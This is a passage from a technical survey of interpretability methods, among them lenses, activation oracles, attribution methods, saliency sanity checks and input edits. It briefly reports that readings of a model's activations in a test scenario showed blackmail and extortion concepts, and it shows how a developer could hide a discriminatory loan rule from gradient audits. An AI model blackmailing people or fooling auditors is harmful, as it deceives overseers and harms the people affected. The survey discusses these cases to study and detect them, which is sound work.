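The Jacobian lens can only show concepts that have single-token names. When Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario that tempted it to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "black" and "ext", the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion", and the reader had to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues also found readings they couldn't interpret, and don't know if these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognise. The lens also doesn't show how the words in a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" relate to each other.

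Their "template lens" handles longer words by returning to something close to a probe. For each of about 12,700 common words $w$, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before $w$ would come next. They averaged the activations at the last position and compared this average, $\mu_w$, with the overall mean $\mu$:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ corrects for directions in which all activations vary a lot, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the inverse stable. The result is a standard linear classifier for whether the model is about to say $w$.

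There is a neat connection to the Jacobian lens. A result called Stein's lemma states that, for normally distributed $x$ and a smooth function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[g(x)(x - \mu)].$$

Let $x$ be the activation and $g$ the probability that the model outputs $w$. If $x$ is normally distributed and $g$ depends only on $x$, the average gradient of $g$ with respect to $x$, which is roughly what the Jacobian lens measures, is proportional to the template. A probe trained on recorded activations would then find the same direction as the average gradient. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and the probability depends on more than one activation, so the match is only approximate.

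The template lens read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" directly. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as words got longer. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" template with the "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Some words also appear in its readings of many texts where they are irrelevant, so the researchers removed those words from the list.

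### Decoders that answer in plain language

The most flexible of these tools are language models that take an activation as input and describe it in sentences. Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) call theirs *meta-models*. The researcher records activations from the model under study, passes them to a second model and trains it to answer questions with known answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks. Their oracles could recover facts and harmful tendencies trained into a model, even when the text being processed didn't mention them. The oracles' own training had included no activations from models altered in this way. On four practical tests, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that read a model's internals.

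An oracle can be asked any question about an activation, whereas a probe trained to detect Spanish text can't show that the model is treating a prompt as a possible trick. But the oracle is itself a fluent language model with its own knowledge and habits, so it will produce a sensible sentence whether or not the activation supports one. If an oracle receives an activation from a text about Paris and replies that the model is thinking about the Eiffel Tower, the activation may encode the Eiffel Tower, or the oracle may have decoded only "Paris" and filled in the rest. Gurnee and colleagues count this kind of invention as an extra risk of methods that describe activations in free text.

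A natural-language autoencoder is trained without labelled answers, and its descriptions may be false even when it scores well. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Researchers train the two together and score them on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. Because the models are trained together, they can learn to use a false statement as a reliable signal for some feature of the activation, which would still let the second model rebuild the activation accurately.

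Gurnee and colleagues tried to prevent this in their "oracle lens" for Haiku 4.5. They first trained a model that converts phrases to template directions, froze it, and then trained the oracle, which suggests short phrases whose directions add up to approximately the activation. Because the converter can't adapt, the oracle has less room to invent a code. It explained on average 31% of the variance of whitened activations. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail scenario, it produced phrases such as "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair". The researchers suspect that their design invents less than a natural-language autoencoder does, but they base this on how it works and have not measured it.

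Decoders can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. The commenter who tested the lens on Qwen2.5-7B had trained several verbalizers on the same task. When he removed the model's written reasoning from the input, they gave the same answer every time. The lens still gave a signal, but it was very faint, at 0.620 against 0.59 for a control that removed random text.

A simple check is to ask the decoder the same question about an activation from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it came from the question and the decoder's prior. This wouldn't catch every error. For example, the oracle that turns "Paris" into the Eiffel Tower would pass, because its answer does depend on the activation.

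## Gradients and exact accounting of a single run

The Jacobian lens averages derivatives over many texts. To explain one output, a researcher can instead use the derivatives from that run alone, or split the output into the terms that the network added up to produce it. Both are forms of *attribution*, which divides an output among the inputs or components that produced it. Attribution doesn't require training a probe or dictionary, so that training can't affect the result. But an output can usually be divided in more than one way, and different methods give different answers.

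### Saliency and gradient saturation

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself. If $S(x)$ is the score that an image classifier gives to one class, the gradient

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

has one number for each pixel. Plotted as a picture, these numbers form a *saliency map*. A common variant multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, $x_i \,\partial S/\partial x_i$. For a linear model without a constant term, these products add up exactly to the score.

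Neural networks aren't linear, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny example of what can go wrong:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

Suppose a model has a single input $x$, and its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$, a small change in $x$ leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 0. Yet setting $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. This is an example of *gradient saturation*, where a feature matters but its gradient at the present input is zero or close to it.

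*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects gradients along the way from a reference input to the actual one. The reference $x'$, or *baseline*, stands for the absence of any feature, such as a black image. The attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

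In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path, where $2\alpha < 1$, and 0 afterwards. The integral of the slope is therefore 1/2, and the attribution is $(2 - 0) \times 1/2 = 1$, which equals the change in the output.

The attributions from integrated gradients always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as *completeness*. Computers approximate the integral with a sum, which takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. The method doesn't change the weights or how the network processes each input, but it explains one run using many others, most of them on artificial inputs. For example, the input halfway between a black image and a photograph is the photograph at half brightness.

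The straight path is also a choice. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), $x_1$ is the smaller feature all along the straight path, so it gets the whole change of 1 and $x_2$ gets nothing. The Shapley method switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all orders. Whichever feature is switched last raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

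They argued for the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to some of the original uniqueness claims. It also gives four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results don't show whether a user needs the axioms, and the completeness axiom has drawbacks as well as benefits.

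### Direct logit attribution

A transformer allows a division that needs no gradients. Because the final residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit of token $t$ is also a sum,

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_c u_t \cdot \frac{h_c}{s},$$

where $h_c$ is what component $c$ wrote at the last position, $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, and $s$ is the factor by which the final rescaling divided the stream. The factor depends on all the components together, but for one finished run it is just a number. This is *direct logit attribution*.

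The worked example of a single head already contained an exact accounting. For the text "black and", the direct path added 1 to the logits of both "black" and "white", and the head added about −0.05 to "black" and 0.91 to "white". The gap between the two logits determines which of the two words the model favors. The direct path added equally to both, so the whole gap, about 0.96, came from the head.

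In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built an interactive program for such readings. A user clicks on an attention head or a neuron to see which words its output promotes or suppresses. In one example, the small model OPT-125m was completing the end date of a war that began in 1732, and the MLP in layer 10 promoted numbers above 32. The tool lists the neurons that contributed most to the step, whereas earlier tools listed those with the highest activations. The two lists can differ because a very active neuron with small output weights adds little to the residual stream.

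The sum is exact, but it covers only what each component adds to the output directly. The previous-token head in an induction circuit, for example, helps a later head find the right place to copy from. It may add nothing directly to the logit of the correct word, so it gets a score near zero, even though the copying would fail without it.

### Tracing the flow of information

To account for such a head's contribution, an explanation has to trace the computation back through the layers. The usual method is activation patching, which reruns the model for each connection it tests. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses one ordinary forward pass instead.

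They treat the network as a graph. Each node is a token's vector at some depth, and each edge is something added to it by an attention head, by an MLP, or by the stream itself carrying the vector on. Every node is then a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, and the importance of one term depends on how close it is to the total:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}.$$

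The double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the terms are (3, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). Their total is (3, 2), which has length 5. Their distances from the total are 1, 3 and 6, so their proximities are 4, 2 and 0, and their importances are 67%, 33% and 0%.

The procedure starts at the vector from which the model makes its prediction. It keeps the incoming edges whose importance is above a threshold, such as 0.04, moves down to the nodes they come from, and repeats. Ferrando and Voita split a head's output among the tokens it attended to by treating the attention pattern of that run as fixed.

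Ferrando and Voita tested the method on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". The routes consisted largely of the heads that earlier researchers had found by patching, but also included several heads that were active nearly every time. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names, those general-purpose heads disappeared and the task-specific ones remained. Finding the routes for 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes reported for an automated patching method.

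In another task the model completes "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Patching needs a contrasting prompt, and the original study used one whose start year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita point out that the model still has to compare years in this prompt, since 00 would be wrong. Their routes hardly changed with 01, but with 00 the heads that do the comparing became less important. They take this as a sign that patching is fragile and subjective. But they compared their own routes, so their results show that any contrast, including theirs, depends on the contrasting prompt.

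A method that needs no contrast can be used on any text. On 1,000 sentences, which components of Llama 2 7B were important depended strongly on whether a token began or continued a word, and some components were active only on code or on text in other languages.

The drawback of flow routes is a less specific answer. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of how language models handle different languages, used them alongside patching and notes that they tend to produce larger circuits with more generic components. This is because the formula measures how much of a vector comes from each term, whether or not that part of the vector has anything to do with "Mary". It also assigns zero to the term (−1, 0) in the example, although removing that term would change the total from (3, 2) to (4, 2). The routes could therefore leave out a head whose only function is suppression.

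### Rewriting a run as one linear map

For some networks the accounting can cover every layer at once, without thresholds. For one given input, every ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a ReLU network is a chain of linear steps in which some neurons are missing, and such a chain amounts to a single linear step. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched Linear Projections and Inactive State Sensitivity for Deep Neural Network Interpretability*, prove that any neuron's total is

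$$v(x) = x \cdot \hat w(x) + \hat b(x),$$

where the weights $\hat w$ and the constant $\hat b$ depend on which neurons are active.

The two ReLU neurons from the beginning have weights (2, −3) with bias 1, and weights (1, 1) with no bias. On the input (2, 1) both are active, so their sum is a map with weights (3, −2) and constant 1, which gives the correct output, 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. On (0, 1) the neuron with the bias is off, so the map has weights (1, 1) and no constant, and it gives the correct output of 1. The map for the first input would have given −1.

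Language models mostly use smoother functions, and their attention and rescaling steps are also nonlinear. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found that the same rewriting still works if the gradient calculation treats part of each nonlinear step as a constant. For example, the Swish function is $\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$. At $x = 2$, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. If the sigmoid is held at 0.881, the function becomes multiplication by 0.881, which gives exactly the same output at that point.

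Golden froze the matching term in each kind of step:

- in the rescaling layers, the number by which the layer divides;
- in the gated MLPs, the output of the Swish function that multiplies the other half of the layer;
- in attention, the attention pattern.

What is left is linear in the token embeddings. Many open models have no bias terms in these layers, so no constant remains either, and the whole model takes the form

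$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^* .$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token $i$, $y^*$ is the vector from which the model predicts the next token, and $J_i^+$ is a matrix for token $i$, with size 3,072 × 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B. The freezing affects only the gradient calculation, so the forward pass and the predictions stay the same.

Golden demonstrated this on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models, up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The standard deviation of the error, divided by that of the true output, was about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. An ordinary Jacobian at the same input didn't reproduce the output.

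On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few singular vectors accounted for most of each matrix, and many of them translated into words that related to bridges or could have come next. Early layers produced no intelligible words.

The map holds only for that one input, because the frozen numbers were computed from it. With Swish, if $x$ rises from 2 to 2.1, the true output rises by 0.109, but the frozen map predicts 0.088. Even at 2, where the map gives the exact output, its slope is 0.88 and the true slope is 1.09. Golden notes that the match doesn't extend to nearby inputs and that a new text needs a new calculation. Golden adds that this matters less for language models, since real inputs are tokens and never fall between two embeddings.

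A deeper limit is that several attributions can be equally exact, because a product can be credited in several ways that all add up. Suppose a gated MLP multiplies 3 from one half by 2 from the other to get 6. Freezing the 3 credits all 6 to the half that output 2, freezing the 2 credits all 6 to the half that output 3, and splitting the product evenly credits 3 to each. Golden's choice for attention has a larger effect because it holds each head's attention pattern fixed. If a word matters because it made a head attend to another word, the frozen map gives it no credit for that. An error of $10^{-6}$ is evidence that the arithmetic is right, but the error would be just as small under some other way of freezing.

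### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Freezing is more useful when it helps pick out a few components that an experiment can then test. A *circuit* is a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers have mostly traced circuits through the features of sparse autoencoders, or through transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP with sparse features. Anthropic's circuit tracing builds a replacement network out of transcoders. Researchers took these approaches because they believed that single neurons mix too many concepts to be useful units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges that belief.

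The paper's benchmark is subject-verb agreement. Given "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers scored each unit in Llama 3.1 8B by its attribution to the gap between the two logits, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns. They kept the highest-scoring units, set all the other units of that type to their average values, and measured how much of the gap survived on 40 new pairs:

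$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}.$$

If the gap is 4 in the whole model, 1 with every unit ablated and 3.7 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.9. A second score, completeness, is unrelated to the property of the same name above. It is the same ratio computed with only the circuit ablated, and should be near 0.

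Two changes made neurons competitive. The first was to measure each neuron's activation before the layer mixes the neurons into its output. The mixed output, used in earlier comparisons, needs circuits about 100 times larger. The second was to replace integrated gradients with RelP, which multiplies a neuron's activation, or the difference between its activations on the two sentences of a pair, by a modified gradient. This gradient treats attention patterns, rescaling factors and the sigmoid in the activation function as constants, and splits products evenly. The result, which the paper calls a "replacement model", has the same weights and forward pass as the original and needs no training.

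With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the sparsity of circuits made from autoencoder features. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. Connections were harder to prune than neurons, and reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 edges. Only MLP neurons were candidates, so the attention layers presumably kept working normally, and the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

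Computing each of these scores is itself an intervention, because it involves ablating most of the model's neurons. So although the tracing belongs with the methods that leave the model unmodified, the evidence that it found the right neurons does not. The paper's case study, on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, also relies on interventions to test what the tracing found. Tracing selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, among them "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing "Texas", for instance, led to the capitals of other states.

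The six groups match those Anthropic found in a different model using a trained replacement network. This is encouraging, but both diagrams were sorted by hand and the similarity between them was not measured. The researchers also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand and chose the strength of each push. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

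### Maps that survive random weights

Some attributions do not depend on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, and recomputed the saliency maps at each step. A map that explains what a network has learned should change greatly as its weights are randomized.

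Plain gradients changed when parts of the network were randomized, and so did GradCAM, which takes the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which gets crisp pictures by discarding negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back, produced the same pictures however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and guided backpropagation, failed in the same way. The pictures from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training.

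Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of an Inception v3 network had been randomized, but the signs of the values lost almost all correlation with the original ones as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture shows in the map whatever the gradients are. Someone who glances at the map can therefore mistake the visible bird for evidence that the network relied on it.

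In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, yet its integrated-gradients map for a handwritten 0 still showed a 0.

Both tests are null controls run on copies, so they leave the network under study unchanged. They have become a standard step. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to its own maps and reports that randomising all blocks changed them a great deal. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map can still mislead.

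### Small changes to the image, the baseline or the model

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to an image that people can't see and that alter the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They attacked gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method that also uses a baseline, on 512 correctly classified photographs. In the examples they show, the highlighted region moves off the object while the label stays the same. This concerns them because a doctor might use the highlighted region to choose where to take a biopsy.

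The two-neuron sum shows how this can happen. At (1.01, 1) its output is 2.03 and its gradient is (3, −2). At (0.99, 1) its output is 1.99 and its gradient is (1, 1), because one neuron has switched off. The output barely changes, but the second feature's gradient changes sign. Large networks have very many boundaries where a neuron switches on or off, so an input is usually near one.

In this example both gradients are correct. The mistake is to treat a gradient, which describes the network at one point, as a fact about the image. Fragility is therefore a less serious problem for someone who wants to know how the network behaves at exactly this input, but hardly anyone uses a saliency map only for that.

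Baselines cause a different problem. Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, so with a black baseline a black pixel gets zero attribution, whatever the network does with it. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) shows maps that miss the dark hull of a boat and the dark top of a boot. A blurred baseline did badly on blurred images, and a noisy one gave erratic scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object. These biases come from the baseline, not the network. In the saturation example, the attribution to $x$ is 1 from a baseline of 0, but 0 from a baseline of 1 or 3.

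Choi and colleagues looked for a baseline that is empty for the specific model being explained. They take a step that makes a copy of the model worse on the image, then search near the image for an input on which the original model's confidence is as low as the copy's confidence on the image. Moving from an empty baseline to the image should raise the model's confidence steadily. On a scale where 1 means a steady rise, ordinary integrated gradients scored between 0.28 and 0.88 on six networks, and their version scored between 0.89 and 0.99. The comparison favours a method designed to start from low confidence, but 0.28 is still a poor score.

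A developer can also change the model so that its explanations look innocent. Suppose a loan model subtracts $z$ from an applicant's score, where $z$ is 1 for people from a certain district and 0 for everyone else. Replace $z$ with

$$q(z) = \text{ReLU}(5z - 2) - \text{ReLU}(5z - 3),$$

which is 0 up to $z = 0.4$ and 1 from $z = 0.6$. Every real applicant has $z = 0$ or $z = 1$, so every decision stays the same. But $q$ is flat at both values, and the gradient for the district is now zero for every applicant. A saliency map would clear the model. Integrated gradients from $z = 0$ would catch it, but an auditor who compared applicants with a typical resident of the same district would see nothing. Two extra neurons are enough for the trick, and training could also produce something like it by accident.

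### What an attribution can't settle

Some of these problems have no technical fix. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when some features are nearly copies of each other. Equally accurate models may rely on different copies, so a ranking that is faithful to each model will change with retraining, and a stable ranking will be wrong about some of the models. The result matters most to people who want to learn about the data. Anyone explaining a single trained model can give up stability with little loss.

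In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study attributions for a single model. They consider every method that is both complete and linear, where linear means that in a model without interactions each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. The paper examines whether such methods can be used to predict how the output would change if a feature changed a little.

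Three models of a single input show the difficulty.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Integrated gradients at 2 | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $2x$ up to $x = 1$, then $3 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in output from the baseline, which is 1 in all three models. Yet raising $x$ would leave the output unchanged in one model, increase it in another and decrease it in the third. A feature can also have zero attribution where the output is sensitive to it. The function $|x - 1|$ equals 1 at both 0 and 2, so its attribution at 2 with a baseline of 0 is 0, even though its slope there is 1.

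Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. They consider a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. The user's decision rule must work for every model that fits either hypothesis. If the class of models includes ordinary ReLU networks, and the baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood in question, no rule can be shown to do better than random guessing.

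This is a worst-case result, and trained networks aren't arbitrary functions. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. They cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival. That conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the values.

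In the table, the plain gradient gets all three slopes right but does not correctly account for the difference between this input and the baseline, which integrated gradients does. Much of the dispute over which method is better comes from not saying whether the question is about slopes or about the difference from the baseline. For larger changes to a feature, neither method is reliable in general, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs. In the loan model, switching $z$ from 1 to 0 would expose the hidden rule in two runs.

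## Changing only the input, and what observation alone cannot settle

Changing an applicant's district in the input to the loan model is an intervention, but it leaves the network unchanged. Sometimes an edit like this is necessary, no matter how much we record.

### The observational floor

Suppose a network looks at pictures of handwritten digits and outputs 1 for large digits (5 to 9) and 0 for small ones (0 to 4). In every recorded picture, the large digits are red and the small ones green. At least four rules fit all of these recordings:

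| What the network reads | Small, green | Large, red | Small, red (never seen) | Large, green (never seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large and red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large or red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Explanations like these are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they fit the existing observations equally well but predict different results from an intervention. More pictures of the same kind would not distinguish them, because none would show a small red digit.

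Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, proved a general limit for such cases. Let $V$ be the set of explanations that fit the data $S$, and let $d(P, P')$ be the share of interventions, up to some chosen size, on which $P$ and $P'$ predict different results. A learner $L$ sees only the data and picks an explanation $L(S)$. Then

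$$\sup_{P^* \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[d(L(S), P^*)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{P, P' \in V} d(P, P').$$

In the worst case, the learner's error rate on interventions is at least half the rate at which the two most different explanations in $V$ disagree. This bound depends only on which situations the data includes, not on how much data there is.

To prove this, let $P$ and $P'$ be the two explanations that disagree most. Both fit the data, so the learner would pick the same answer whichever was true. Wherever they disagree, that answer is wrong about at least one of them. Its error rates under $P$ and $P'$ therefore add up to at least $d(P, P')$, so at least one of them is at least $d(P, P')/2$.

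In the digit example, suppose an investigator starts from a small green digit and may make only one edit, either recolouring it red or swapping it for a large green digit. The shape rule and the colour rule disagree on both edits, so $d = 1$ and the floor is 1/2. An investigator who always answers "shape" is wrong every time if the network uses colour. Tossing a coin between the two answers gives an expected error of exactly 1/2, whichever of the four rules is true, and no method has a lower worst-case error. Running both edits identifies the rule.

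The bound concerns the worst case. An investigator with good reason to expect the colour rule can do better on average, but that reason cannot come from the recordings. The bound also applies to recorded activations, because a unit that tracks colour and a unit that tracks size are equally active on every picture in the example. It does not apply to someone who reads the weights, since a network that uses colour has different weights from one that uses shape.

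### One network, thousands of explanations

Recordings can also leave open how a network computes something even when its behaviour is completely known. Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR:

$$h_1 = a + 2b, \quad h_2 = 2a + b, \quad g_1 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), \quad g_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 3), \quad y = \tfrac{1}{3}(g_1 - 2g_2).$$

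| $a, b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

One explanation is that $h_1$ signals "$b$ is 1" by reaching 2, $h_2$ signals "$a$ is 1" in the same way, and the next layer computes "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$". Another is that $h_1$ already signals "$a$ or $b$" by reaching 1, $h_2$ signals "$a$ and $b$" by reaching 3, and the next layer only passes these on. The explanations place the "or" and "and" computations in different layers, but both fit every activation on every possible input, so no input edit can decide between them. Copying the value of $h_1$ from one run into another would refute both, since it can produce outputs such as 2/3 and 1/3 that neither predicts.

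Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of this sort a small network allows. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then listed all 85 circuits that still gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates.

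They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could implement them. They tested each match by intervention, requiring that changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching neurons have the same effect on the output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements in total. So explanations can be non-unique even when they are tested by intervention.

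As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, possibly because the network had less spare capacity.

These are toy networks, but similar results exist for language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied three small language models on two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Overwriting 12 selected neurons could make a model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had this effect, two smaller groups with no neuron in common each produced it alone. A claim to have found "the" neurons responsible would have been wrong in those cases.

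Alternative circuits may also be different descriptions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one copying task, varying only how common the copied words were. Connections that seemed specialised for one group of words, such as rare ones, also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to follow two different rules.

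Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only needs an explanation to predict or control behaviour. This is reasonable for alternatives like those Makou and colleagues found, but less so in the XOR example, where an engineer who wanted to disable "$a$ and $b$" would target $h_2$ under one explanation and $g_2$ under the other.

### Editing one digit at a time

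Editing the input can distinguish between explanations that predict different behaviour. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on pictures of three handwritten digits, each with a hue between green (0) and red (1). The first digit is a pointer to one of the other two. A small pointer selects the left one, and a large pointer selects the right one. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is large. For example, if the pointer is a 7 and the digit on the right is a 9, the label is 1. In the training pictures, large digits were always close to red and small ones close to green.

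Ordinary convolutional networks trained on up to 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either changing its hue or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. A rule based only on hue differs from those labels on about 27%, so the networks had evidently learned to use hue. The figure is no higher because many edits, such as recolouring a digit that the pointer does not select, don't change the answer under either rule.

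More data helped only if it contained exceptions. When one digit in ten had a random hue, disagreement fell from 28% after 100 training pictures to 3% after 60,000. When one in a hundred did, disagreement was still 13% after 60,000. An investigator may therefore be able to avoid edits if the recordings include enough naturally mismatched cases, but this takes a lot of data when such cases are rare.

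Khanzadeh and colleagues tested how many input edits it takes to find out what a trained network reads. They built 18 networks in which each digit passes through a single unit, and recorded the units and outputs on 3,000 ordinary pictures. Their procedure starts with every rule that fits those recordings.

1. Find the smallest edit to a picture for which two remaining rules predict output probabilities more than 0.05 apart.
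2. Run the network on the edited picture.
3. Discard every rule that predicted the wrong output.
4. Stop when no edit up to a chosen size separates the remaining rules.

Every surviving rule then predicts the network's response to all edits up to that size, provided the true rule was on the starting list. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this a certificate. With a limit of 0.5 on the total change in hue, a certificate took an average of 13.6 edits per picture, out of about 210 possible ones. The researchers checked the certificates by running every permitted edit. The starting list contained the true rule for 96% of pictures, and all the certificates for those pictures held. Among the rest, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

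Each certificate covers one picture and its neighbourhood, and doubling the limit raised the average to 37.6 edits. The need for a list of every candidate rule is harder to meet. The researchers knew how their networks were built and could describe every candidate rule with 72 numbers, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

### Minimal pairs

A picture and its edited copy form a *minimal pair*, two inputs that differ in one respect. With text, a researcher can give a model "The nurse finished her shift" and "The nurse finished his shift" and compare the probabilities of the next word. The weights are the same in both runs, so any difference in the output must come from the edit.

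Joshi and colleagues place causal questions on a ladder, with correlations at the bottom, the effects of interventions in the middle, and what would have happened in one particular case at the top. Input edits can address the top kind because an investigator can run the same input with and without the edit. Most experiments outside computing don't allow this. A doctor, for example, can't give a patient a drug and also see how that patient would have done without it.

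Making sure that only one thing has changed is harder. Replacing the name "Mary" with "Mohammed" alters gender, suggested religion, length and possibly the number of tokens, and the output may depend on any of these. Joshi and colleagues describe a related problem for autoencoders trained on pairs of texts. If every pair that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, training can't recover sentiment separately. Some pairs have to change one without the other.

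Single edits can also miss effects that depend on a combination of features. If the digit network follows the "large and red" rule, a small green digit still gives an output of 0 after it is recoloured red or swapped for a large green one, but making both changes gives 1. Under the "large or red" rule, a large red digit keeps its output of 1 after either edit alone. Someone who tried only single edits on either digit would conclude that neither size nor colour matters.

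### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP change many different combinations of an input's parts and summarise the results as one number per part. They need only the model's outputs. The user first divides the input into parts, such as words or image patches, and decides how to switch a part off, for example by deleting a word or painting a patch grey.

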